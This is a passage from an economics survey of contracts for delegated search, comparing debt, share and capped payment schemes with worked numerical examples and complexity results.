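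A contractor that breaks even on average still faces a good deal of risk. It gains 80 if omega succeeds but otherwise loses 5 or 35, so it loses money four times in five. Limited liability rules out negative payments, but the contractor still bears its search costs. Hoefer and colleagues assume an agent who cares only about its average profit, but a small laboratory might well refuse these terms or ask for more.

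The company also has to set the debt levels correctly. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts in general are sensitive to small errors in the principal's beliefs. If the company thought omega had a one in four chance of success, it would set omega's debt level at 160 and pay 80 for a success. A contractor who knew the true chance was one in five would expect to be paid 16 on average for a project that costs 20, and so would develop only alpha.

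### Postl's two-project model

Postl (2004), in *Delegated Search*, had earlier studied a principal who must choose between two alternatives. An agent can learn the payoff of each at the same fixed cost. The principal observes only the payoff of the alternative she ends up with, not the agent's effort or what he learns. The agent can therefore investigate one alternative, invent a figure for the other and claim the cost of both.

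Postl identified a condition under which the principal can still obtain the first best. Beyhaghi and Cai describe it as a condition for delegating without loss when there are two boxes with the same cost. If the condition fails, the search may be inefficient even though the principal leaves the agent no surplus.

Hoefer and colleagues need no such condition, and their result covers any number of projects with any costs. The difference may arise because Postl's agent reports to a principal, who then chooses, while the agent in Hoefer and colleagues' model can hand over only a project he has investigated. Their contract would fail without that restriction, because the contractor could hand over omega untested and have a one-in-five chance of collecting 100, or 20 on average, without spending anything on the search.

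### Agents with tastes of their own

The debt levels also do not solve the problem when the agent gets a private benefit from some results. In an ordinary contract problem, one can subtract an action's private benefit from its cost and treat the agent as if he cared only about money. In a search problem, an action is a whole search plan, and its private benefit depends on which result the agent finally hands over, so adjusting the costs of individual projects does not have the same effect. Hoefer and colleagues solve the problem in two special cases.

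In the first, each project either yields one possible prize or yields nothing. A prize is worth a to the agent and b to the principal, and project i's index without payment is a − c/p. The principal proceeds as follows:

1. Drop every project whose cost is at least p(a + b), since the two parties together cannot gain from it.
2. If a remaining project has a negative index, include the payment that raises the index to zero.
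3. Take the projects in descending order of these indices.
4. For each one, compare leaving its index alone with raising it to the index of a project already placed. Choose whatever leaves the principal the most on average.

To raise a project's index by one unit, the principal must raise the payment for its prize by one unit, which she owes only if the agent hands over that prize. The algorithm is greedy because she settles each project's place relative to the earlier ones before considering the rest. Hoefer and colleagues justify it with an exchange argument. If an optimal order differs from the algorithm's, she can move projects one at a time until the two orders match, without being worse off at any step.

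For example, suppose the company has only omega and gamma, the technology that costs 5 and saves 100 half the time. The contractor owns a patent on gamma and will earn a fee of 15 if the company adopts it. Gamma's index without payment is 5. Omega's index reaches zero if the company pays 100 for a success, and at that payment the contractor tries gamma first. The company keeps 100 half the time and otherwise has a one-in-five chance of keeping 140, for an average of 64. A payment of 105 raises omega's index to 5, and the contractor then tries omega first because ties go to the project that leaves the company more. The average rises to 67, so the company should pay the extra 5. If the fee were above 30, matching gamma's index would cost the company more than it gained, and it should let the contractor start with gamma.

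The company would earn only 64 by doing the search itself. It can earn more with this contractor because the patent fee helps pay for the search, so the first best is no longer an upper limit on what the company can earn.

The second case has identical projects and a single kind of prize that the principal values. The agent may also find results that appeal only to him. Hoefer and colleagues show that some optimal contract has at most two phases, with the same payments throughout each phase. In the first phase, the principal pays enough for the agent to accept her prize as soon as he finds it. In the second, she pays less, and the agent keeps looking for something he likes better.

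A version of their example with ten projects shows why she might use both. Each project costs 0.1. With probability 0.1 it yields a prize worth 2 to the principal and nothing to the agent, with probability 0.1 it yields a prize worth 2 to the agent and nothing to the principal, and otherwise it yields nothing. The agent's index is 1 without any payment, so the principal must pay him 1 to make him accept her prize as soon as he finds it, which leaves her 1. If she pays nothing, he keeps searching and hands over her prize only if he never finds his own.

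When seven projects remain, he fails to find his own prize with probability 0.9⁷, or 0.478. The gamble is then worth 0.96 to her, less than the 1 she can secure. With six projects remaining, it is worth 1.06. She should therefore pay 1 for a prize from any of the first three projects and nothing for one from the other seven, even though all ten are identical. In general, she can find the best contract by checking every length for the first phase together with a short list of possible payments for each phase.

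For projects with several prizes that both parties value, nobody knows whether there is a fast method for finding the best contract. In every case Hoefer and colleagues solve, the best contract never pays more for a prize than it is worth to the principal, but they have not proved that this holds in general.

### Finding the best share

Many principals would prefer to pay the agent a single percentage of the payoff rather than set a separate schedule for every project. Let R be a plan's average payoff and C its average search cost. If the agent's share is s, the agent earns sR − C on average and the principal keeps (1 − s)R. As long as the agent follows the same plan, raising s only moves money from the principal to the agent. The principal's best share is therefore the lowest one at which the agent follows some particular plan.

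There are few enough of these shares to check them all. A project's induced index is the largest of several straight lines in s, one for each group of top payoffs, so it is convex and piecewise linear. The agent's plan can change only where two indices cross, where an index crosses the payment for some result, or where an index reaches zero. Hoefer et al. and Ezra et al. both use this to find the best share in polynomial time. With 100 projects and five possible payoffs, *n*²*m* is 50,000, while the number of possible search orders has 158 digits.

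For alpha and omega, the list is short enough to check by hand.

| Share | What happens there | Average saving | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.194 | Alpha's index reaches zero | 77.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.417 | Omega's index reaches zero | 77.5 | 45.2 |
| 0.523 | Omega's index overtakes alpha's | 110 | 52.5 |
| 0.541 | Omega's index passes the payment for 55 | 110 | 50.5 |
| 0.714 | Omega's index passes the payment for 100 | 110 | 31.4 |

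The best share is 15/77.5, or about 0.194. With that share, the contractor develops alpha and then stops. It breaks even on average, and the company keeps 62.5. Only the first and third rows change the contractor's plan. The last two would matter if the contractor started with alpha, but by then it starts with omega.

The company forgoes the better search because it would have to pay the contractor a larger share of every saving. Adding omega raises the average saving by 32.5 and the average search cost by 17, so an owner would gain 15.5. But the company can get the contractor to begin with omega only by also raising the contractor's share of alpha's savings. The average payment then rises from 15 to 57.5, an increase of 42.5, which is more than the added saving. The company would prefer to pay the larger share only if a success with omega saved at least about 264, instead of 240.

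### Paying for results alone

A principal may be unable to tell which project a result came from, so the payment can depend only on the result. Ezra and colleagues study contracts of this kind. The restriction makes no difference for alpha and omega, because each possible saving can come from only one technology. The company could promise 100 for a saving of 240, 30 for a saving of 100 and nothing for a saving of 55.

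Paying by project instead of by result makes a difference when two projects can produce the same result. Suppose the company has gamma and another technology that costs 8 and saves 100 with chance 0.4. With separate payments of 10 for a gamma success and 20 for a success with the other, the company keeps 61, the first best. If it must pay the same for any saving of 100, paying 10 gets it only gamma and leaves it 45, while paying 20 gets it both technologies and leaves it 56. At 20, the contractor makes a profit of 5 because it receives 20 for a gamma success when 10 would have been enough.

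The best payments can also be lower for a larger saving. If the company has alpha and gamma, it can obtain the first best of 76.25 by paying 10 for a saving of 100 and 20 for a saving of 55. Alpha can produce either saving, but gamma produces only the larger one, so paying less for the larger saving avoids overpaying for gamma. Dütting and colleagues point out that optimal contracts in general can reward a better outcome less. A contractor with such a contract might deliberately reduce the saving to collect the larger fee. If payments may not fall as the saving rises, the company does best by paying 15 for either saving, which leaves it 73.75.

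Ezra and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best contract in polynomial time if the number of possible results is fixed. A contract with *m* results is a point in *m*-dimensional space, where each coordinate is the payment for one result. Three kinds of comparison determine the agent's best plans: which projects have higher indices, which results pay more, and which results pay more than each project's index. The points where two compared quantities are equal lie on flat surfaces, which divide the space into regions. Inside a region no comparison changes, so the agent's best plans stay the same. The principal's average earnings under any one plan are linear in the payments, so some corner where surfaces meet is at least as good as every other point. The algorithm calculates her average earnings at each corner and picks the corner where they are highest.

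This method extends the search for a single percentage to more dimensions, which requires much more computation. With ten projects and three results, it uses up to about 6,600 surfaces, which could meet in tens of billions of corners. The method shows that the problem is tractable in theory, but a company would need to discard most of those corners before it could use the method.

The complexity of finding the best contract is an open question when the number of results can grow with the problem. Ezra and colleagues construct problems in which the agent has at least about *n* to a power proportional to *m* different best responses, even when the agent is never paid less for a better result. Any method that lists them all is therefore too slow. A faster algorithm may still exist, since Pandora's rule finds the best search plan without listing the vast number of possible plans.

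### How much a share contract can lose

In the example, the best share costs the company 15.5 out of a possible 78. The loss can be much worse with more projects. Dütting and colleagues describe a family of problems that shows why, and Hoefer and colleagues carry it over to search by letting each project have one certain payoff. With three projects, the numbers could be:

| Certain payoff | Cost | Payoff minus cost | Lowest share at which the agent chooses it | What the principal keeps |
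|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each payoff is ten times the one before, but to obtain it the principal must cut the share she keeps by a factor of ten, so she never ends up with more than 1. If she instead pays 97.2 for a payoff of 100 and nothing for any other payoff, she keeps 2.8. Adding projects and spacing the payoffs further apart can bring the ratio between what she keeps under the two schemes as close as one likes to the number of projects.

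This family needs a different payoff for every project. Ezra and colleagues show that the loss can still grow in proportion to the number of projects when there are only three results. One is a failure. The other two are kinds of success that are both worth 1 to the principal, though she can tell them apart. The construction works as follows:

1. Project i succeeds with probability 2^i/2^(n+1), so each project is twice as likely to succeed as the one before.
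2. It costs (2^i − i)/2^(n+1). Its expected payoff minus cost is therefore i/2^(n+1), which grows slowly along the list.
3. To make the agent try project i under a share contract, the principal must offer at least 1 − i/2^i of every success. Her own part shrinks about as fast as the chance of success grows, and she never keeps more than n/2^n on average.
4. The first kind of success occurs with probability exactly equal to the project's cost. If she pays 1 for it, these payments cover the cost of every investigation.
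5. She pays a tiny amount for the second kind, which makes the agent work through the projects in the right order and stop at the first success. She keeps almost the whole value of these successes, which comes to an amount proportional to n²/2^n.

If a success is worth 1,000 and there are ten projects, the principal keeps 7.4 under the best share and can keep almost 23.0 under the other contract, about 3.1 times as much. With five projects, the ratio is about 1.7.

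The construction proves that no general guarantee holds for shares, but few real projects resemble it. The last of its ten projects costs 99 per cent of what it brings in on average, and the better contract pays the full value of one success and almost nothing for another that is equally valuable. For ordinary contracts, where the agent takes a single action, Dütting and colleagues report that shares do badly only when there are many actions to choose from and both rewards and costs vary widely.

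The loss is also limited. When a rising share s moves the agent from one plan to the next, the average payoff minus search costs increases by (1 − s) times the increase in the average payoff. This is at most (1 − s)R, the amount the principal keeps at that share, where R is the new plan's average payoff. At a share of 1 the agent searches like an owner, so these increases add up to the first best. If the agent's plan changes at K shares, the best of those shares therefore leaves the principal at least 1/K of the first best.

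For alpha and omega, K is 2, which guarantees the company at least 39. In general, Ezra and colleagues show that the loss grows at most in proportion to *n*²*m*, which is well above the factor of order *n* in their construction. The true worst case lies between the two.

### When results are correlated

All of these methods rely on independent payoffs, since otherwise the agent does not face Weitzman's problem, but small cases with correlated payoffs can still be easy. In the earlier correlated version of the example, omega can succeed only if alpha saves 100, and the best plan is worth 80.5. The company can pay 15 for whichever amount alpha saves and 65 for omega's savings. The contractor starts with alpha. If alpha saves 100, a 0.4 chance of being paid 50 more just covers the cost of trying omega. The contractor breaks even on average, and the company keeps the 80.5.

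For large cases, however, Ezra and colleagues prove that with correlated payoffs it is NP-hard to find a contract that guarantees any fixed fraction of what the best contract earns. This is true even if the search can only succeed or fail. The principal then has only one payment to choose, so the result covers both share contracts and general ones.

The proof uses a large collection of cheap projects and one expensive project that is certain to succeed. Each cheap project succeeds with probability 1/k and costs 1.5/(k + 1). If some k of the cheap projects between them succeed in every possible situation, the agent can try them one after another at an average total cost of 3/4, and the principal can keep at least 1/4 by offering a share of 3/4. Otherwise the cheap projects overlap so much that no share makes them worthwhile, and the principal must pay for the expensive one.

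Suppose an algorithm guaranteed half of the best possible earnings. The proof sets the cost of the expensive project at 15/16. If the k complementary projects exist, the best possible earnings are 1/4, so the algorithm has to earn at least 1/8, which requires a share of at most 7/8. If they do not exist, any share below 15/16 earns nothing, so the algorithm has to choose at least 15/16. The chosen share would therefore reveal whether the k projects exist, which is NP-hard to determine. The same argument works for any other fraction.

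### Handing over several results

An investment firm may want a portfolio from its agent instead of a single investment. Pashkovich and colleagues study share contracts for this case, with a matroid describing which combinations the agent may hand over. A matroid is a rule, such as a limit of one investment per industry, under which repeatedly adding the best item that still fits always produces the most valuable combination.

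The agent's problem remains easy, because Singla's version of the greedy algorithm solves it exactly. The list of shares to check also remains short, with at most 20*n*²*m*² entries. But it is hard to compute how much the principal would earn at any one of these shares. The agent investigates a project only if the results already chosen leave room for it, so the computation requires the probability that they do.

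Suppose each project is a possible link between two towns in a network, and the principal has no use for a link if other links already connect its towns. To value a late project, she needs the probability that its two towns are still unconnected after the earlier projects have succeeded or failed. Computing this probability is the two-terminal reliability problem. It is #P-hard even if the network can be drawn without crossing links, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

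Pashkovich and colleagues show that finding the best share is essentially equivalent to this kind of problem, provided one may add duplicate projects. To prove that the contract problem is at least as hard, they build cases in which only two shares could be best. At a share of zero, the agent investigates one free project, which earns the principal β. At a share just below 1, the principal's earnings almost exactly equal the probability that the final project is still needed. The better share shows which number is larger, so one can find the probability to any desired accuracy by repeating the comparison with different values of β.

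The principal can find the best share in polynomial time under simpler constraints, where the agent may hand over any *k* results or the limits are nested, such as at most two investments per industry and five in the whole portfolio.

Pashkovich and colleagues also give randomised algorithms that come as close to the optimum as desired in two cases. In the first, the projects' largest contributions, measured as payoff times probability, are not too different in size, which includes identical projects. In the second, each project has a single possible prize and the number of different prize sizes is fixed. With two prizes per project, the problem is again at least as hard to approximate as the reliability problem, even with at most five different outcomes in all. No one knows whether the reliability problem has a fast approximation for general networks. Other researchers have shown that the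 two-terminal problem is at least as hard to approximate as counting the independent sets of a bipartite graph, and how hard that is remains a major open question.

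## Choosing payments when the agent knows of other projects

Hoefer and colleagues propose setting a debt level for each project, which requires the company to have a complete list of the contractor's projects. But a specialist contractor often has ideas the company has never heard of. Durandard and colleagues therefore study a principal who knows only one of the agent's projects, such as an inventor's prototype or an industry's standard method. The agent knows all his projects, and the principal cannot see him search them. The principal can base the payment only on the payoff of the one result the agent hands over.

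The principal has no basis for assigning probabilities to projects she cannot name, so she judges each contract by its worst case. A contract's guarantee is the lowest average amount it could leave her across all possible lists of projects that include the one she knows. She wants the contract with the highest guarantee. In the example, the company now knows about alpha but not what else the contractor might try.

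### The ceiling

The contractor may have no project except alpha. The first best is then 62.5, so the company cannot keep more than that on average. A guarantee must hold in this case too, so no contract can guarantee the company more than 62.5.

The same ceiling applies if the company offers a menu of contracts or lets the contractor hand over several results, because a contractor who has only alpha would still need to cover its costs.

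### Why a share contract fails

The earlier share of 0.194 leaves the company the full 62.5 if alpha is the only project. Suppose the contractor can also adapt an existing process at no cost, which would save 1 and earn the contractor 0.194. Alpha's induced index is zero at that share, so the contractor hands over the existing process and never develops alpha. The company keeps about 0.8. The existing process could save even less and still end the search, so the guarantee is zero. The contractor would make the same choice if adapting the process cost 0.1.

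Durandard and colleagues show that the worst case has this form whenever a better result never reduces what either party receives. Under such a contract, the agent is willing to hand over the highest payoff he has found. If he investigates alpha, his other finds can't lower that payoff or what the principal receives from it. Another project can therefore hurt her only if it leads him to skip alpha, which he does when he has already secured a payment above alpha's induced index. The worst project for her is certain to yield the lowest payoff that gives him such a payment. A risky project hurts her less because the agent can still investigate alpha if it fails.

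The company could offer a larger share to make the contractor hold out for more. For shares *s* up to 2/3, alpha's induced index is 77.5*s* − 15, so a free project must save more than 77.5 − 15/*s* to end the search. The company's guarantee is the part it keeps of that saving:

(1 − *s*)(77.5 − 15/*s*).

The guarantee is highest, at 24.3, when *s* is √(15/77.5), or about 0.44, and shares above 2/3 do no better. This is less than two-fifths of the ceiling. A free project that saves 43.5 is enough to stop a contractor with that share. Even if no such project exists, the company keeps only 43.4 from alpha, because it pays the contractor much more than alpha costs.

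### Debt at the known project's index

The company can guarantee itself 62.5 by paying the contractor the part of any saving above 70, which is alpha's own index. The company then keeps the smaller of the saving and 70, and alpha's induced index is zero.

To see why this works, let the contractor have any other projects at all. It has no reason to investigate a project whose induced index is negative, and every other project has an induced index at least as high as alpha's. One of its best plans is therefore to leave alpha until last, and this plan can go in two ways:

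1. The contractor finds a saving above 70 before it reaches alpha. It collects a payment and skips alpha, and the company keeps 70.
2. The contractor finds no such saving. It is indifferent about developing alpha, so it does what the company prefers and develops it. The result it hands over is then at least as good as alpha's, so the company keeps at least alpha's capped value.

Alpha's capped value averages 62.5. It is independent of the earlier results, so its average is still 62.5 when the contractor reaches alpha. In both cases, the company keeps at least 62.5 on average. This equals the ceiling, so no other contract guarantees more.

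With the existing process that saves 1, the company now keeps 62.5 instead of 0.8. The contractor would receive nothing for that process, so it has no reason to stop there.

If the extra project is omega, the company keeps 64 on average, as it did earlier with a debt level of 70 for both projects. The contractor makes an average profit of 14, which the company could have kept if it had known about omega and set a separate debt level for omega.

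### Every contract that reaches the ceiling

Debt at 70 is one of many contracts that guarantee 62.5. Let *v* be the known project's expected payoff minus its cost. The main theorem of Durandard and colleagues comes down to two conditions. A contract has the highest possible guarantee if and only if

w(x) ≤ max(0, x − *v*) for every payoff x, and E[w(x₀)] = c₀,

where x₀ and c₀ are the known project's payoff and cost. The first condition sets a minimum debt level. The agent receives nothing for a payoff up to *v*, and whenever he does receive something, the principal keeps at least *v*. Under the second condition, the average payment for the known project just covers its cost, so the principal extracts its full net value if the agent has nothing else.

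Both conditions are necessary. If a contract violated the first at some payoff, the agent would stop searching once he found a free project certain to yield that payoff, and the principal would get less than *v*. If it violated the second, she would get less than *v* when the agent had only the known project. The conditions are also sufficient, by the argument just given for debt. When the payment is positive, the principal keeps at least *v*, and when it is zero, the agent is willing to investigate the known project.

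For alpha, *v* is 62.5. The company could pay the agent 80 per cent of any saving above 62.5. Economists call this debt plus equity, because the agent receives a share of what remains after the debt. The company could instead pay everything above 62.5, up to 30. Both contracts pay 30 if alpha saves 100 and nothing if it saves 55, so the average payment is 15, which equals alpha's cost. A fixed bonus of 30 for any saving of at least 100 would also work. A flat fee of 15, whatever the saving, has the right average but breaks the first condition.

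The table shows what the company keeps on average under five contracts, depending on what the contractor has besides alpha.

| Payment to the contractor | Nothing else | A free saving of 1 | A free saving of 44 | A free saving of 65 | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4 per cent of the saving | 62.5 | 0.8 | 35.5 | 52.4 | 62.5 |
| 44 per cent of the saving | 43.4 | 43.4 | 24.6 | 36.4 | 43.4 |
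| Everything above 70 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 64 |
| 80 per cent of everything above 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63 | 69.6 |
| Everything above 62.5, up to 30 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The last three contracts have the same guarantee but lead to different searches. If the contractor has a free saving of 65, it goes on to try alpha only under pure debt, because the other two contracts already pay it something for the 65. With omega, debt plus equity is best for the company, which keeps 98 of a saving of 240 instead of the 70 it keeps under pure debt. Under the capped contract, the contractor never tries omega, because a one-in-five chance of 30 is worth less than the cost of 20.

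### Choosing among debt, equity and a cap

A principal who looks only at guarantees has no reason to prefer one of these contracts to another. Durandard and colleagues add one feature at a time to the model to find out when each contract is best.

Pure debt is best when the agent can draw from the same project repeatedly. Suppose the contractor could develop alpha as often as it liked, at a cost of 15 and with a fresh result each time. The best search would then be worth 70, since a project's index is what a searcher would earn from an unlimited supply of identical projects. To guarantee 70, the company can never pay more than the excess over 70. For alpha that excess averages exactly 15, the cost of developing it, so the company must pay all of it for every payoff that alpha can yield. Under the 80 per cent contract, a contractor with a free saving of 65 would take its payment of 2 and stop,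 leaving the company 63. Under pure debt it would keep developing alpha until it saved 100, and the company would get 70.

Debt plus equity suits a principal who can divert some of the value before she pays the agent. Under pure debt, the company keeps none of any saving above 70. If alpha saved 100, the company could hide 30 of it, pay the contractor nothing and keep whatever it could salvage from the hidden part. If it can salvage a fifth of anything it hides, it has no reason to hide anything as long as it keeps at least a fifth of each extra unit of saving. The contractor's share of each extra unit must therefore not exceed 80 per cent. The contractor still needs 30 for a saving of 100 and cannot receive anything for a saving of 62.5. The only way to meet all these requirements is to pay exactly 80 per cent of everything above 62.5, at least for savings up to 100.

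A cap helps when the agent dislikes risk. This benefit doesn't appear with Alpha, because all three contracts make the same payments for its two payoffs. Suppose the known project costs 10 and pays 40 with chance 0.5, 80 with chance 0.25 and 120 with chance 0.25. Its expected payoff minus cost is 60, and its index is 80. Pure debt pays the agent 40 a quarter of the time. A contract that pays him the excess over 60, capped at 20, gives him 20 half the time. Both average 10, but a risk-averse agent would demand a smaller premium under the cap. Durandard and colleagues call the capped contract capped-earnout debt, after the earnout, an extra payment that a company's buyer may promise the seller if the business does well.

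The model also applies to an inventor who needs cash and sells a claim on a future result to a cautious investor. If the claim pays the investor the first 70 of whatever the inventor finds, and alpha is the only project the investor knows of, the investor can safely value the claim at 62.5. According to Durandard and colleagues, an inventor who wants the highest sale price would design the same contract as the principal would.

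### Hiring several agents in sequence

Suppose one contractor has alpha and another has omega. The company knows about these two projects, but each contractor may have others. Durandard and colleagues show that the principal should sponsor agents one at a time and offer each a personal debt contract. She can treat each agent as a project whose index is that of his known project:

1. Rank the agents by the indices of their known projects.
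2. Offer the first agent a debt contract at his known project's index.
3. If the result he hands over is worth at least as much as the next agent's index, stop and use it.
4. Otherwise, keep the result as a fallback and go to the next agent.

In the example, the company first hires the contractor with omega, at a debt level of 140. If omega succeeds, the company pays 100 and keeps 140. If the first contractor finds nothing worth at least 70, the company hires the second at a debt level of 70. This guarantees the company 78, the value of the best search through the two known projects.

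The guarantee holds whatever other projects the contractors have. Each contractor the company hires leaves it with at least the capped value of that contractor's known project. The company stops only when the value it keeps is at least as high as every remaining index, and a capped value never exceeds its project's index. The company therefore ends up with at least the highest capped value among the known projects.

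The sequence matters because the company would have to cover both contractors' costs if it hired them together. Search costs would then average 35 instead of 32, so the company could keep at most 75.

### Why a single choice favours shares

Debt is an unusual answer in this literature. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, used the same worst-case criterion and found that the best contract is a share contract. In that model, the agent chooses one action, with a known cost and payoff distribution, and cannot try another afterwards. The principal knows only some of the available actions.

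Carroll explains the result with an agent who receives a third of the output. If a known action would earn him 400 after his costs, he will switch to an unknown one only if it earns him at least as much. The principal receives twice what she pays him, so she can count on at least 800. In general, a lower limit on the agent's earnings under a share contract implies a lower limit on the principal's.

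If the known action costs c and has an average payoff of E, the best share is √(c/E), and it guarantees (√E − √c)². For alpha, the share is 0.44 and the guarantee is 24.3. The best share in the search problem gives the same figures because both of alpha's payments are above its induced index at that share. The index then equals the average payment minus the cost, which is alpha's value to an agent who can make only one choice. Unlike in the search problem, no fixed contract in Carroll's model does better than 24.3.

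*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that shares are optimal. The proof starts with any contract and defines U as the most the agent could earn under it from a known action.

1. The worst case adds a single unknown action. Its payoffs are as bad for the principal as they can be while still earning the agent at least U.
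2. Finding this action is a linear programming problem. Its dual supplies two numbers, λ and μ, such that the principal's part of every payoff is at least λ times the agent's payment plus μ. Her guarantee is λU + μ.
3. Raise the agent's payments until this relation holds exactly at every payoff. The payments now lie on a straight line. The known actions earn the agent at least as much as before, so the guarantee has not fallen.
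4. Remove any fixed payment, since it does not affect which action the agent chooses. What remains is a share of the payoff.

A risky alternative shows why debt fails when the agent can choose only one project. Suppose the contractor can take a free gamble with a 1% chance of saving 100 and nothing otherwise. With a debt level of 70, the contractor earns 0.3 on average from the gamble and nothing from alpha after costs. If it can choose only one, it takes the gamble, and the company keeps 0.7 on average. If it can search, it tries the gamble first and develops alpha when the gamble fails, so the company keeps about 62.6 on average.

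Search can also be described as a single choice, in which each action is a complete search plan. An agent who could develop either alpha or omega could also develop omega first and go on to alpha if omega failed. Durandard and colleagues point out that the principal can therefore rule out some lists of actions, such as a list with exactly two projects and no plan that combines them. Carroll's principal has to allow for such lists, and Carroll notes that the proof requires a rich range of possible actions.

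Shares remain optimal under some other kinds of uncertainty about a single choice. Dütting and colleagues describe a case in which the principal knows every action's cost and average payoff but not how the payoffs are distributed. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) likewise studies a principal who is unsure how effort affects results. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) examines whether shares still work well when a principal deals with agents repeatedly and learns from their choices. Durandard and colleagues say that shares perform well there because the periods can be treated separately. In search, by contrast, all the investigations contribute to one final result.

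Kambhampati and colleagues show that Carroll's principal can also raise her guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, by drawing the agent's share at random. This helps because the agent may barely prefer an unknown action to the known one at one share, but not prefer it at another. In the search problem, randomising cannot raise the guarantee, because an ordinary debt contract already achieves the highest possible one.

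### Where the guarantee can fail

The worst case for a share contract is plausible, since many contractors could find some quick and mediocre improvement. Protecting against it costs the company nothing if alpha is the only project, because the debt contract and the 19.4 per cent share both leave it 62.5. But debt leaves the company worse off than the share when the contractor has a much better project. If that project is free and saves 1,000, the company would keep only 70 under pure debt, compared with 806 under the share, 250 under the 80 per cent contract and 970 under the capped one. The worst-case criterion ignores how likely the company thinks such a windfall is, but the company could at least use that information to choose among the contracts with the highest guarantee.

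Carroll suggests that people who write contracts may be content with terms that perform reasonably well across a range of rough models, rather than maximising a worst case. That is a more plausible reason to use these contracts, but it does not require a guarantee of exactly 62.5.

The ceiling rises when the company knows of a second project, but the company may not be able to reach it with one schedule of payments. If it knows that a single contractor has both alpha and omega, the ceiling is 78. To reach 78 when there are no other projects, the payments for alpha's two possible savings, 55 and 100, must add up to 30, and the contractor must make no profit on average. So if the contractor also had a free project worth either amount, any payment for that amount would end the search. To keep 78 from a free saving of 100, the company could pay at most 22 for it. It would then have to pay at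 least 8 for a saving of 55, so a free saving of 55 would leave it no more than 47. No schedule can therefore guarantee 78. Debt at 70 guarantees 64, so the best guarantee lies between 64 and 78.

The company must also know alpha's cost and payoffs accurately. If alpha really costs 16, a contractor with no other project will refuse to start at a debt level of 70, and the company gets nothing. Lowering the debt level to 66 raises the average payment for alpha to 17, which is enough even if the company has underestimated the cost by 2, but it reduces the guarantee to 60.5. The lower guarantee seems worth accepting if the company's estimate comes from a brief proposal.

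A slightly lower debt level also removes the need to rely on the contractor's goodwill. At a debt level of 70, the contractor gains nothing on average from developing alpha. Paying 1 per cent of low savings, the adjustment described earlier, does not protect the guarantee by itself, because it raises alpha's induced index to only 0.275. A free saving of 28, which pays 0.28, would then end the search. If the company also lowers the debt level to 69, alpha's induced index rises to 1, no saving below 70 pays enough to stop the contractor, and the guarantee is 61.7.

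The proof also requires alpha's payoff to be independent of the other results. Suppose, for example, that the contractor has a free test that reveals what alpha would save. The contractor would develop alpha only after learning that the saving would be 100, so the company would keep 70 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 35. A similar problem arises when the agent has private knowledge of the odds, and it becomes central when he draws repeatedly from one source.

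Finally, the model assumes that a failed investigation costs the principal nothing. The agent pays for the search, and the worst result he can hand over is zero. If each failed attempt at omega disrupted production and cost the company 10, the debt contract would leave it 56 on average instead of 64, and the 80 per cent contract would leave it 61.6. Both are below the supposed guarantee. The capped contract would still leave the company 62.5 because the contractor would not attempt omega. A principal exposed to damage from failed attempts therefore has reason to limit the agent's reward for very high payoffs, even though this discourages the risky searches that debt was meant to encourage.

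## Contracts for repeated draws from one source

Many agents draw repeatedly from one source instead of choosing among different projects. A laboratory may test one compound after another from the same chemical family, and a recruiter may interview candidates from the same pool. Every draw has the same cost and payoff distribution, as in the classical search problem, so the index is a single threshold and the agent should stop at the first result above it. The contract only has to govern how long the agent searches and, in some models, how hard he works.

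For example, a company hires a contractor to test compounds. Each test costs the contractor 8, and a compound's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The index is 60, as calculated earlier. Four compounds in ten are worth more than 60, so a search that stops at the first such compound takes on average 2.5 tests, costs 20 and yields a compound worth 80. The first best is therefore 80 − 20 = 60, which equals the index because the supply of compounds is unlimited.

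### A bonus for reaching the threshold

If the company knows the source but cannot see the tests, it can obtain the first best with a single bonus. Ulbricht sets the bonus for any result above the threshold z at

c ÷ P(x > z),

and pays nothing for lower results. In the example, the bonus is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. A contractor that has found nothing above 60 can pay 8 for a 0.4 chance of earning 20, so it breaks even and is willing to continue. Once it has a compound worth more than 60, no later find could earn it more, so it stops. The company keeps 80 − 20 = 60 on average.

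A bonus slightly above 20 would make the contractor strictly prefer to continue, but even a much larger bonus would not change where it stops. Under a share contract, the threshold depends on the size of the payment. A contractor with share *s* stops at the first compound worth more than 100 − 40/√*s*. The company does best by offering a 25 per cent share, at which the contractor accepts any compound worth more than 20. The company then keeps 45, the contractor earns 5, and the remaining 10 of the first best is lost because the search ends too soon.

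A debt contract at 60 does as well as the bonus. It pays between 0 and 40 for a successful compound, with an average of 20. If the contractor may also have projects that the company does not know about, debt is the safer choice, as it was when the agent could redraw alpha.

### When only the agent knows how good the source is

Specialists often know more than their clients about the prospects of a search. Ulbricht shows that this does no harm if the company can verify the search, because it can then refund the cost of each test, and the contractor has no reason to misreport the source. Hidden search alone does no harm either, because a company that knows the source can use the bonus. But if the company can neither count the tests nor judge the source, it can't tell whether a compound worth 40 reflects a poor source or a contractor that gave up early.

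Suppose the source is equally likely to be rich, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, or poor, with values spread evenly from 0 to 64. The contractor knows which it is. The best threshold for the poor source is 32, and half its compounds exceed that, so the matching bonus is 16. If the company asks the contractor which source it has and sets the bonus accordingly, a contractor with the rich source will call it poor. It can earn 16 for any compound above 32, and finding one takes 1.47 tests and costs 11.8 on average. The contractor's average profit is therefore 4.2 instead of zero, and the company keeps an average of 50 instead of 60.

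The company can prevent the lie by raising the bonus for the higher target by 4.2, to 24.2. It can also make the lie less profitable by lowering the target for the poor source. A lower target is easier to reach, so it needs a smaller bonus, and the rich source has less of an advantage in reaching it. The best compromise is a target of about 24 with a bonus of 12.8. The contractor with the rich source would then gain only 2.3 by lying, so the company can lower the bonus for a compound above 60 from 24.2 to 22.3. The contractor chooses between the two bonuses before it starts, and its choice reveals which source it has.

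| Payment to the contractor | Company keeps, rich source | Company keeps, poor source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 60 | 32 | 46 |
| A choice: 22.3 above 60, or 12.8 above 24 | 57.7 | 31.2 | 44.5 |
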